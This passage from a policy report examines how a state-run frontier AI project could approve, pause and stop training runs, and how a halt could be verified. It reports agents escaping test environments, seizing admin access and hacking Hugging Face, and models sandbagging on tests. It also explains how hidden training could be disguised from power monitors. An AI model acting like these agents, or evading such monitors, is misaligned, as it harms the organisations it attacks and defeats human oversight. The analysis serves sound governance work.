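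The plan gives most of the authority to a civilian-led Board of technical experts. Congress would give the Board the legal power to approve or refuse large training runs and internal uses of the finished model. A partial precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, no more than three of them from one party. The Energy Department can reject the safety board's recommendations, whereas the AGI project would have to obey its Board.

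### Starting a run

The project would need funding before it needed permission to start a training run. Federal agencies begin preparing a budget more than a year before the financial year starts, so an official asking Congress to fund a particular run would have to guess its design about two years ahead. Congress would therefore do better to fund staff and computers and let the project choose its runs.

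Annual funding would still disrupt the project. When Congress misses its deadline and passes a stopgap funding bill, agencies usually cannot start new programmes. When it passes no funding bill, much of the government stops work, as it did for 43 days in autumn 2025. The White House budget office also releases agencies' money in instalments, so the president's staff could slow a training run without discussing its safety.

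Somebody then has to allocate the computers. The Energy Department's main programme for allocating time on its largest supercomputers takes applications once a year, for work that begins the following January, which is far too slow for frontier research. The heads of those computing centres can also assign some time as they see fit. A frontier project would probably have to work mostly in that way, with a director who can move computers between teams from week to week.

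Before a large run, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe in the setting where it will happen. The Board would vote on a safety case at several checkpoints:

- before pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data
- after pre-training, before the project refines the model with methods such as reinforcement learning
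- before anyone in the project uses the model for research or other work
- whenever the project wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computers

Each vote needs a supermajority. On a five-member Board that would probably mean four votes, so any two members could block a run, and a party with three members could not approve a run alone. Two empty seats would also stop the project, unless the law counted only the members in office.

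Builders in some other dangerous industries have to meet a numerical standard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which expects a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. In the proposed project, a separate team would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster at every checkpoint. The team would have no other job, so that a wish to continue the project would not bias its estimates. These estimates would be rough at best, because experts disagree widely about the risks.

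Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the project may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. This is because the plan puts the burden of proof on the engineers, who could not start training a model without first showing that it was safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to show that a model was dangerous.

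A Board that can refuse a run does not make anyone responsible for starting one. At its nuclear facilities, the Energy Department designates an official to authorise each start-up, and certain restarts, after a readiness review. The director of an AI project could likewise authorise each run by signing an order that states its budget, the computers it will use, the tests to be done during it and the results that would halt it. Congress would then know to question the director if the run went wrong.

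### Small runs and changes of plan

Researchers prepare for a large run with many small ones, in which they try different settings, look for bugs, or remove one component at a time to see what it does. jhallard describes work with no reliable method, in which experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain and leaders make critical decisions in a hurry. Requiring approval for each experiment would slow this work greatly. Thirty two-day experiments, each designed using the results of the last, would take 150 days instead of 60 if each had to wait three days for approval.

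Hastings-Woodhouse would have the Board concentrate on the largest model. The project could do this by giving each team a monthly allowance of compute to use without the Board's approval, with a limit on any one run. But a small run can still be dangerous, because compute is a poor guide to capability, as Anthropic's models have shown, and a little further training can give a large model new abilities. Runs that build on the newest model should therefore still need approval, and the limit would have to fall as methods improved.

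Engineers also change the plan in the middle of a large run, adjusting the data or the learning rate. The operator of a US nuclear reactor can alter the plant without the regulator's permission unless the change meets any of several criteria, such as more than minimally raising the likelihood or consequences of an accident. An AI project could likewise let engineers record routine changes and return to the Board only with those that undermine the safety case. Because the engineers would decide which changes were routine, auditors would have to check a sample of those decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving the audit work to a special inspector general with technical expertise.

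Automated research would strain any such system. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that if AI made research 30 times as fast, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. The plan therefore sets a hard limit on how much AI can speed up research.

### Calling a pause and ending it

Under this plan, even a junior engineer could have the largest run stopped. An engineer who suspects an extreme and imminent danger tells a designated contact, who halts the run. Senior colleagues take turns as the contact, and whoever is on duty stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If the teams find the threat credible, they report it to the Board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.

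Someone with the power to halt training might stop a billion-dollar run out of malice or excessive caution. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting junior staff only request a halt, but notes that letting them impose one is the safest policy, because a model might escape control before a manager could review the request. Toyota lets any worker on a production line stop the line by pulling a cord. The expense is tolerable if a pause needs senior approval to continue past the first hour, since an hour costs about $420,000 on a run that costs $10 million a day.

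The president could also order an immediate halt, for example if the run provoked a diplomatic crisis. The order would have to go through the same contact, because the project would keep its data centre disconnected from outside networks to protect the weights. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests sending warnings from the project to the president through a version of CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to send the president urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay in delivering that intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one.

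The project would require staff to report a dangerous ability well before it became serious enough to force a pause. For instance, a model that could guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon would be far past the point where the project had to stop. Tests for such abilities are expensive, and a model may detect a test and perform below its ability. Engineers could therefore also act on a model's behaviour, such as an attempt to break out of the training environment. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the project should also pause if there is clear evidence that nobody can test for these dangers in time.

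Restarting is deliberately harder than stopping. The technical team must bring the Board a new safety case with an emergency plan, and a supermajority must accept it. OpenAI set itself a looser condition in September 2026, when it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which OpenAI judges for itself.

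Officials would have their own reasons to continue development. That same week, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. A president with that view could put much more pressure on a state project than on OpenAI. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the president could halt a run but not resume one, though the strength of that protection would depend on the law behind the Board.

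Officials can be willing to stop a model, as Anthropic found in June. But Commerce had not paid to train Fable 5, so Lutnick did not have to explain any wasted money to Congress. An official who paused a state training run would be admitting a problem with the government's own project.

Hastings-Woodhouse would put intelligence on foreign projects in a separate division to keep fear of a rival from distorting these decisions. A team that wants to go faster has a motive to exaggerate how close the competition is. The same division would plan for a long pause, in which the United States would tell China that the American project had stopped, ideally show it verifiable evidence of the danger, and start talks on a treaty. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, so at least the disclosure is imaginable. Telling China about the pause would also be risky, because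 if its government did not believe the evidence, it would see a chance to catch up.

### A $1 billion run with a 45-day pause

Suppose a state project trains a model for 100 days at a cost of $1 billion, or $10 million a day, nearly all of it for computers. At $2 per chip-hour, this pays for about 208,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform about 7 × 10^26 operations over the 100 days. Pre-training takes the first 30 days and reinforcement learning the other 70.

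Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to report to the Board at regular intervals, such as quarterly, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. They would also report each time effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computing for better methods, grows by a set factor. Company policies cited in the paper set that factor at two (OpenAI), four (Anthropic) or six (Google DeepMind). If the project's previous model used 10^26 operations and its methods have not changed, staff would report on days 28 and 56 with a factor of two, on day 56 with a factor of four, and on day 84 with a factor of six.

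On day 40, the model finds a way out of its test environment, much as OpenAI's models did in July. No scheduled report is due, so detection depends on an engineer noticing. One does, and the contact halts the run within minutes. The Board extends the pause the next morning. Engineers take 45 days to repair the containment and write a new safety case, and on day 85 four of the five members vote to resume.

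| What happens to the run | Last day of training | Cost charged to the run |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 100 | $1 billion |
| 45-day pause, 85 per cent of the computers reassigned | 145 | $1.07 billion |
| 45-day pause, all the computers idle | 145 | $1.45 billion |
| The same, but reinforcement learning starts again from the beginning | 155 | $1.55 billion |
| Cancelled on day 40 | 40 | $0.4 billion |

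Idle computers cost $450 million because the government pays for them whether or not they are used. Switching them off would save only about $20 million in electricity, while reassigning them helps far more. The 85 per cent figure matches OpenAI's experience when it restricted work on Astra in August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

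A state project built around one model would have less other work ready for its chips during a pause, so it should keep a list of safety experiments to run then. If the idle chips were used for a similar model with the same flaw, the pause would achieve very little.

The budget could turn a pause into a cancellation. If Congress had provided exactly $1 billion and the computers sat idle during the pause, the money would run out on day 100, with only 55 days of training done. The director would have to ask for another $450 million while explaining why the model had escaped. Officials who foresaw this would be slow to call a pause. Congress could avoid the problem by initially setting aside a reserve that the project could spend only on pauses.

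The $400 million already spent by day 40 should not affect the decision, because it cannot be recovered either way. Officials should compare the cost of waiting with the harm that waiting might prevent. If an escaped model could do $100 billion of damage, a $450 million pause would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of an escape by at least 0.45 percentage points. Reassigning most of the computers during the pause would lower that threshold to about 0.07 points. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, which is a reason to pause on fairly modest evidence when the delay itself does little harm.

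A 45-day delay can do a lot of harm. If the model would have led the field from day 100 until a rival's release on day 190, the pause halves its time in the lead. The pause would also use up half of a three-month lead over a foreign competitor, or about a fifth of the seven-month lead that jhallard thought American laboratories had over Chinese ones in early 2026. A delay of the same length also does more harm than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

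### Deciding who gets the model

Hastings-Woodhouse's list of checkpoints does not include release. The Board would judge technical safety and leave strategic choices to the rest of the government. On day 145, the Board might say which uses of the new model were safe enough, but other officials would choose among them. They could keep the model for government agencies, share it with selected partners, release it to everyone or withhold it. The project could still use a model that nobody outside ever sees, for instance to help train its successor.

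The armed forces would press for early access and perhaps exclusive use. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that the Pentagon buys access to AI but does not control it, because private companies with their own risk tolerances do the training and testing. State ownership would give the government that control, and the same government would consider both the military's requests and the safety objections to them.

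A government would be especially tempted to keep a model secret if it were good at hacking. Spies can exploit a software flaw only until somebody repairs it, while defenders would want to use the model to find and repair flaws first. US agencies already face this choice when they discover a single flaw, and they have a formal process for deciding whether to tell the manufacturer. A decision about the model would cover every flaw it could find. Secrecy would also deprive officials of outside testers, such as the Amazon researchers who found the jailbreak in Fable 5.

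The best evidence of how officials would choose partners comes from a privately owned model, Anthropic's Mythos. In the spring of 2026, around 50 organisations, including the NSA, could use it, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, but the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

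Both worries were reasons to say no, so the episode cannot show which mattered more. It does suggest that officials weighed their own access against other people's even when someone else owned the model and the computers, whereas in a state project they would be dividing up their own computers.

A public release would bring in money. To recover $1.45 billion in the 45 days before the rival's release, the model in the example would have to earn about $32 million a day after serving costs. Developers also use users' corrections and preferences to train their next models, and jhallard considers this one of the main reasons that leading laboratories stay ahead. A project that kept its models secret would not get this information, and its later models would probably be worse.

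Elections could affect when a model is released. If the run began on 1 June 2028, it would end on 9 September without a pause, about eight weeks before the presidential election. With the pause, it would end on 24 October, two weeks before the election. An administration might rush out a popular free model in those two weeks, or hold back one that threatened voters' jobs. No such case is publicly known, but opponents would suspect political timing even if the date was a coincidence. Congress could reduce the suspicion by requiring a decision within a fixed number of days of the Board's vote, with published reasons.

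Supporters of public ownership disagree about release. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want publicly owned models to be open, transparent and responsive to the public. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the companies' research into something like national laboratories and running their data centres like local water or power utilities. The journalist Spencer Ackerman also wants public ownership, but in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction, and governments do not publish the designs of such weapons. Officials who took both views seriously would have to choose between openness and secrecy for each model.

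### Whether officials would decide better than companies

No state-owned project is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. The only observations of how officials act come from their treatment of private models, and other claims about how a state-owned project would work are based on argument.

The main argument for public ownership concerns the profit motive. Charles Jennings, who used to run an AI company, made it in a 2023 Politico essay, which Portside republished as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. He asked whether AI's "nuclear codes" should belong to executives who answer to a few billionaire shareholders or to a government that answers to its citizens, and proposed that a federal commission of experts take charge of the most advanced models. Sam Altman has mused publicly that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI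 CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Ackerman adds that a senior Anthropic researcher still works on AI despite putting the chance that it kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. That is a good reason to want outside control, but a weaker reason for state ownership, since a state project would probably hire many of the same people. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only at about the level of harm set in the FRONTIER Act. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model does not by itself make smaller harms legal. But a company that helps write the rules for its own industry does have an interest in high thresholds.

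Schneier and Sanders argue that OpenAI and Anthropic began by trying to resist commercial pressure but then gave in to it. They would nationalise the two companies only if investors abandoned them, which looked far off after Anthropic's successful stock market debut in November. Their point about incentives does not depend on investors leaving. They also think a public owner could save money by ending the companies' duplicate training runs and limiting the computing used for training according to the public benefit.

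The companies' behaviour in 2026 only partly fits this account, since commercial pressure evidently did not prevent every pause. Besides OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But these pauses came mostly after models had misbehaved, and Anthropic had previously suggested that it would not need one (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The pauses are therefore better evidence that companies react to incidents than that they would stop in response to a warning.

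Adam Thierer replies that public ownership would replace the profit motive with political motives. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that officials would choose which companies succeed, companies would compete for favour, and whoever controlled the models could penalise unwelcome opinions. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board that regulated airline routes and prices, and Kahn concluded that abolishing the board was the only solution.

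The airlines were private, so Kahn's experience is evidence against heavy regulation at least as much as against state ownership. The pull would probably be stronger in a state project, where officials would be judging their own product. But Thierer's preferred remedies, broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, would leave the developer to decide whether to halt a dangerous run, and they do not answer Jennings's question about who should hold that power.

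By June 2026, Jennings had changed his position and wanted something like the approval of new medicines, in which companies own and develop their models but must convince a group of experts that the most powerful ones are safe to release. Ufberg reports this change in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, along with a warning from the economist Samuel Hammond that a government buying an AI company would probably damage what it was trying to control. Approval before release would address much of Jennings's original concern at far lower cost, but it would not cover decisions about training or internal use, which state ownership would change most.

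Jennings's own stories are also among the better arguments against trusting politicians with technical decisions. As an adviser in Washington, he met members of Congress who asked why nobody could just unplug a misbehaving AI, and one who thought AI was a fad. Lockwood (2024) offers a partial reply in *A critique of the call for public AI*. The contractors behind national laboratories such as Oak Ridge have worked with the technology industry for decades, so a state project could hire people who understand the work. But running supercomputers takes different skills from training frontier models, and officials with less expertise could still overrule expert staff.

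jhallard's objection is that even well-informed officials would see the wrong things. They can measure benchmark scores and completed checklists. They cannot easily see how fast a team learns from its experiments, or which laboratory will lead in six months. Staff would start working to the measures and writing documents to protect themselves. This is an informed prediction, but nobody has tested it on a state project.

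A slower project may also be what the public wants, at least for the most dangerous models. jhallard thinks the objection could weaken with time. If automation leaves a laboratory dependent on 15 executives rather than 200 irreplaceable researchers, the government will find it much easier to control, because it has long managed executives at defence contractors. Taking over a laboratory later might therefore do less damage than taking it over now.

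People on every side of this argument cite China. In 2023, Jennings rejected a pause on the grounds that China would benefit most. Thierer thinks nationalisation would lose the race with China by weakening private competition, and Trump cites the same race as a reason not to slow down. The threat from China cannot settle who should own the developers if it supports such different conclusions. A state does, however, have the advantage of better intelligence on how close its rivals are.

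According to Hastings-Woodhouse, another advantage of a single state project is that it could apply one set of rules for pausing without the risk of a less careful American company overtaking it. That holds only if private frontier training has stopped. Foreign competition would remain, and in September 2026 it appeared to worry President Trump more than it worried OpenAI. The company halted its most advanced training in the same week that Trump ruled out slowing down. One week under one president is weak evidence about governments in general, but it is a reason to doubt that removing the profit motive would be enough to make these decisions more cautious.

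## What it takes to make a stop order effective

An official who signs a stop order depends on other people to halt the right computing jobs and find every copy of the weights. Officials then have to check that both were done.

### Halting a training run

Engineers at the developer, or at the cloud company that owns the computers, stop a run through the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. If they have time, they first save a checkpoint. To continue the run properly, they need the weights, the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the seeds of the random number generators, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling training speed. Reinforcement learning is harder to pause, because some machines generate attempts at tasks while others update the weights, and the two groups can be at different points.

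Large training runs often stop and restart. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run failed unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. *PHOENIX* (2026) measured an ordinary restart at 150 seconds in a small run, plus the time to repeat any work since the last checkpoint. Checkpoints in that run were almost three hours apart, so halting it without saving would lose less than three hours of work. Officials who think a model may do harm in the next few minutes can therefore demand an immediate halt with little loss. The larger expense of a pause comes later, while the chips sit idle.

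Training runs are easy to move because they are easy to resume. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training system that tries to save a checkpoint when its operator needs the chips for something else, and can resume on a different number of chips. If officials halted a run, a developer with a second data centre could similarly resume it there from a checkpoint. A stop order therefore has to cover the checkpoints, wherever they are, as well as the computers in the original data centre.

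### Checking that training has stopped

The simplest way to prove compliance with a stop order is to disconnect the data centre from its main and backup power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as feasible within a year, since inspectors need only measure the power draw, account for on-site generators and perhaps use thermal cameras. But cutting the power also shuts down everything else in the building. If the computers stay on, inspectors have to distinguish training from other work.

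A chip's power use can help reveal whether it is training a model. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work. They could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

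Operators can disguise training they want to hide, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried recording the permitted work first and flagging anything that looked different. On one Nvidia H200 chip, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on a clean first recording. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recording that set the alarm's sensitivity, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control the machine during that recording.

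A frontier run uses so many chips that putting a probe on each would be inconvenient. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the same rhythm in the power supply to a whole data centre. Their method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. By greatly varying the work in each step, an operator could hide a run in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation. The method also relies on the chips working in sync, so it may do worse on reinforcement learning, where many chips generate text at their own pace.

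A limit on computing would be much harder to enforce than a complete halt. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format and the data, so an operator can do its declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for its declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster format. It fell to 5.9 per cent under the tightest conditions they considered, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work.

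These sensors have to be in a building that inspectors know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining them with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which can also expose a secret data centre. They consider these human sources the closest to ready, and expect that operators could evade the technical methods until researchers have done much more work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres, but say that controls built into the chips lack even working prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic.

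| Method | What it could show | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power and read the meter | The computers are off | Usable now |
| Inspect known data centres | Which chips are there | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any violation, including a secret site | Usable now, with unknown reliability |
| Probe on each chip's power supply | Training or other work | Tested in the laboratory |
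| Power meter for a whole data centre | Training or other work | Tested in simulation |
| Recorder on the network | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Design |
| Monitoring built into chips | Which programs ran | Some security features exist, but not a reliable system |

Researchers designed most of these methods for governments that distrust each other. A government dealing with a company on its own territory can use simpler ones, because it can put an inspector in the control room, demand the scheduler's logs and prosecute an executive who falsifies them.

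### Restricting or withdrawing a released model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model by no longer sending it requests and then shutting down the servers that run it. Officials can check whether public access has ended by trying to use the model. They also have to check with any cloud companies that sell access to it.

Milder measures are often enough. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have Homeland Security consider requiring a range of responses, from slowing a model down to replacing it with an earlier version. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants officials to restrict first and shut down only when nothing less will do. The right measure depends on the danger:

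- Limiting capacity helps when the harm grows with the amount of use, as in mass automated hacking. It does little against a model that could give one person the recipe for a weapon.
- Cutting off particular users works only if the developer can identify them, as Anthropic could not in June.
- Disabling one capability, for example with a classifier that blocks certain requests, keeps the rest of the model available. It is only as good as the block, and users may find a way round it.
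- Falling back to an earlier version keeps customers' services going, provided that the older model lacks the same flaw and the developer still has the computers to run it.

Ending inference is the surest of these measures and the most disruptive. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that a careless shutdown could badly disrupt the services that depend on a model, and calls for ways to limit the damage. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them in a worse state than if it had never started. When officials can wait an hour, they could let agents finish or undo their current tasks but not accept new ones.

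Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready, as TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests. But the second supplier may not have enough computers if thousands of customers switch to it at once. Officials may also withdraw the backup if they are worried about an ability that all the leading models share. A hospital or power company would be safer with an older model or a procedure that staff can carry out without AI. The Kill Switch Act would make Homeland Security consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability, but does not explicitly require the department to do so again before ordering a shutdown.

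Customers abroad have no say in an American order. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that by July other governments had become wary of Washington's power over models they used, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". Abrupt withdrawals may persuade some foreign customers to move to open-weight models, which no government can switch off. Officials who want to keep the power to stop models therefore have a reason to use it sparingly.

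### Why internal use can continue unnoticed

When a developer withdraws a model from the public, its staff can keep using it without customers noticing. A power meter probably wouldn't reveal this either, because the model is doing inference whether it writes code for its developer or for a customer. To find out, officials would need access to the company's logs or an employee willing to tell them.

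The Kill Switch Act defines the companies it covers by the technology they offer to others, so a developer could argue that Homeland Security has no power over a model the developer has never offered to anyone.

Even a developer that wants to stop using a model internally can miss a copy, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Researchers make many versions of a model, and several teams may be running them at once.

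### How long it took to stop OpenAI's models

An internal OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol left their test environment while the company was testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards off. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and those on call advise that the test need not stop |
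| 5 July | Staff discover that models have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Models reach the open internet |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in and contains them |
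| 23 July | Staff report that the research model and its close relatives are shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find another copy from the same family still running, and shut it down |

Detection was the slowest part. The alarm that led to the discovery came 11 days after the models reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped the tests within about a day, but took six days to end all work on the research model and ten to find the last known copy.

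OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May an internal team had seen a model reach the internet without permission, and the alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It had the technical means to stop the tests throughout, but the people on call did not think they needed to, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the models were doing.

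A government stop order would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that the models carried out about 17,600 actions on Hugging Face's systems in two and a half days, and that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. Officials could not have ordered OpenAI to stop until somebody knew the models were OpenAI's, which was a week after the intrusion ended. In an incident this fast, only the developer or its victim can act in time. A government can require the developer to have working monitoring and staff with the authority to stop a test, and it can make sure the model stays off afterwards.

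OpenAI has a new 30-minute rule for serious alarms. It is also building a system to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alarm, and tools to halt every test of a given kind across the company. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

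Switching off a model also does not undo what it has done. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 19 July, a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, said in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that the switch has to reach what an agent "can do and touch". A stop order for an agent should also require the developer to cancel the agent's passwords and look for anything it has left running.

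### Custody of computers and weights

Without custody of the computers or the weights, officials have to trust the developer to keep a model off. If officials control the computers, they can stop anything running on them, but the developer may have a copy of the weights elsewhere. If officials hold the only copy of the weights, the developer cannot restart the model on any computer, though it could still train a similar one if it kept its data and methods.

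Developers already restrict their own staff in this way. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Weights are very large files, so a slow transfer gives security staff time to notice a theft. The same limits would make it harder for a developer to secretly move a model before inspectors arrived, but only if someone outside the company could check the settings.

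A government could go further and make itself one of the parties that must consent before anyone runs a model. The simplest version, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes, requires a password from each party. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed dividing the weights so that no party has a complete model. One party might be able to recreate the missing part by further training, so they measured how much training this would take, using image recognition and video games. The amount depended more on which part was missing than on how large it was. Their models were tiny by today's standards, and a frontier developer could pay for a great deal of retraining, so the protection remains unproven for frontier models.

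A third approach lets the developer run a model without being able to copy it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the start-up Mithril Security built a small demonstration in which a custodian lends a model to a borrower. The borrower runs the model on its own computers but cannot access the weights, and the custodian receives reliable data on how much the borrower uses it. If a government agency were the custodian and the developer the borrower, officials could see internal use that they would otherwise miss. The developer would have to hand over the weights before it could keep a copy, so in practice these controls would have to be in place before training begins.

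Requiring several parties to consent makes a model easy to stop, perhaps too easy. Suppose three parties must all agree before a model can run, and each is independently unavailable or unwilling 2 per cent of the time. The model would be off for about 21 days a year. If any two of the three were enough, it would be off for only about ten hours a year, but no single party could stop it. Requiring all three might suit a dangerous research model that nobody depends on, while requiring two would be better for a model that hospitals use.

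A shutdown system can also be misused. Marlin warned that criminals might steal access to the system, hold it for ransom or fake an order. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect against a rogue official but slow down an urgent stop. One compromise would let one official pause a model for a few hours but require a second to extend the pause.

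### What state ownership would and would not solve

Custody does not control copies that have already been leaked or published, and the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that other people can modify published weights. A government can order websites to remove the files and domestic cloud companies not to run them, which would deter ordinary businesses from using them. But it cannot remove private copies or control computers in an uncooperative country. Barnett and colleagues list models that work only on particular hardware as a possible remedy for leaked weights, but they rate this idea, too, as far from ready.

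Nationalising the developer would not recover those copies, but it would remove the limits created by the developer's secrecy or reluctance. Officials would control the computers and the weights, and could read the logs of internal use without a subpoena. They would not need to persuade a company to give up a profitable product, although they might have to persuade the agencies that used it.

Ownership would not by itself make detection faster. OpenAI owned its models in July and had full access to its records, yet it took 11 days to notice the problem and later found that it had missed a copy. Services that relied on the model would still fail when it became unavailable, and the damage could be greater if tax offices or the armed forces depended on the state's own model. However, a state could pay to keep an older model running as a backup when a private company would not find it worthwhile.

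Outsiders might find it harder to check that a state project had stopped, because the operator and the inspector would both work for the same government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests putting verification hardware in government and even military data centres, where it might matter more to other countries than in commercial ones. The hardware could show that a run had stopped there, but a government could continue the run in a data centre that lacked the hardware.

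## Models that states already build or own

Public bodies in several countries already build AI models, so there is some direct evidence of who decides on starting, stopping and releasing a model that the state owns. None of these models is publicly known to be at the frontier. China also requires private developers to get permission before a public launch, which allows a comparison of state ownership and state permission within one country.

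### Apertus and the researchers who run it

The best-documented case is Switzerland's Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Training the larger one took about 6.7 × 10^24 operations on up to 4,096 chips. CSCS provided the computing through a grant. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, also received 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the federal group of universities and research institutes.

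A steering committee decides the Swiss AI Initiative's resources and strategic direction. The two universities have equal votes on it, while CSCS, which runs the computers, has only an observer. The initiative's website lists Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut as committee members, and they are also two of the three leaders of Apertus, so some of the people who can cut the project's resources also run it. This is normal for university research, but Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a state AGI project tries to prevent it by giving the vote on large runs to an outside Board.

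Swiss politicians have little say over the model. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports, from an interview with Imanol Schlag, the third leader, that the scientists did not want to answer to politicians or give up decisions about their project. The team itself wrote the eleven-article charter that sets how the model should behave. It then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97 per cent of the principles.

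The state's strongest means of control is its power to grant or refuse computing time. According to EPFL's page on the Swiss AI Initiative, outside reviewers judge applications for large, year-long grants on criteria such as scientific excellence and expected impact. A refusal could end a project without anyone deciding whether its model was safe. Once a run was under way, it continued by default, because each computing job on Apertus queued the next one after starting properly.

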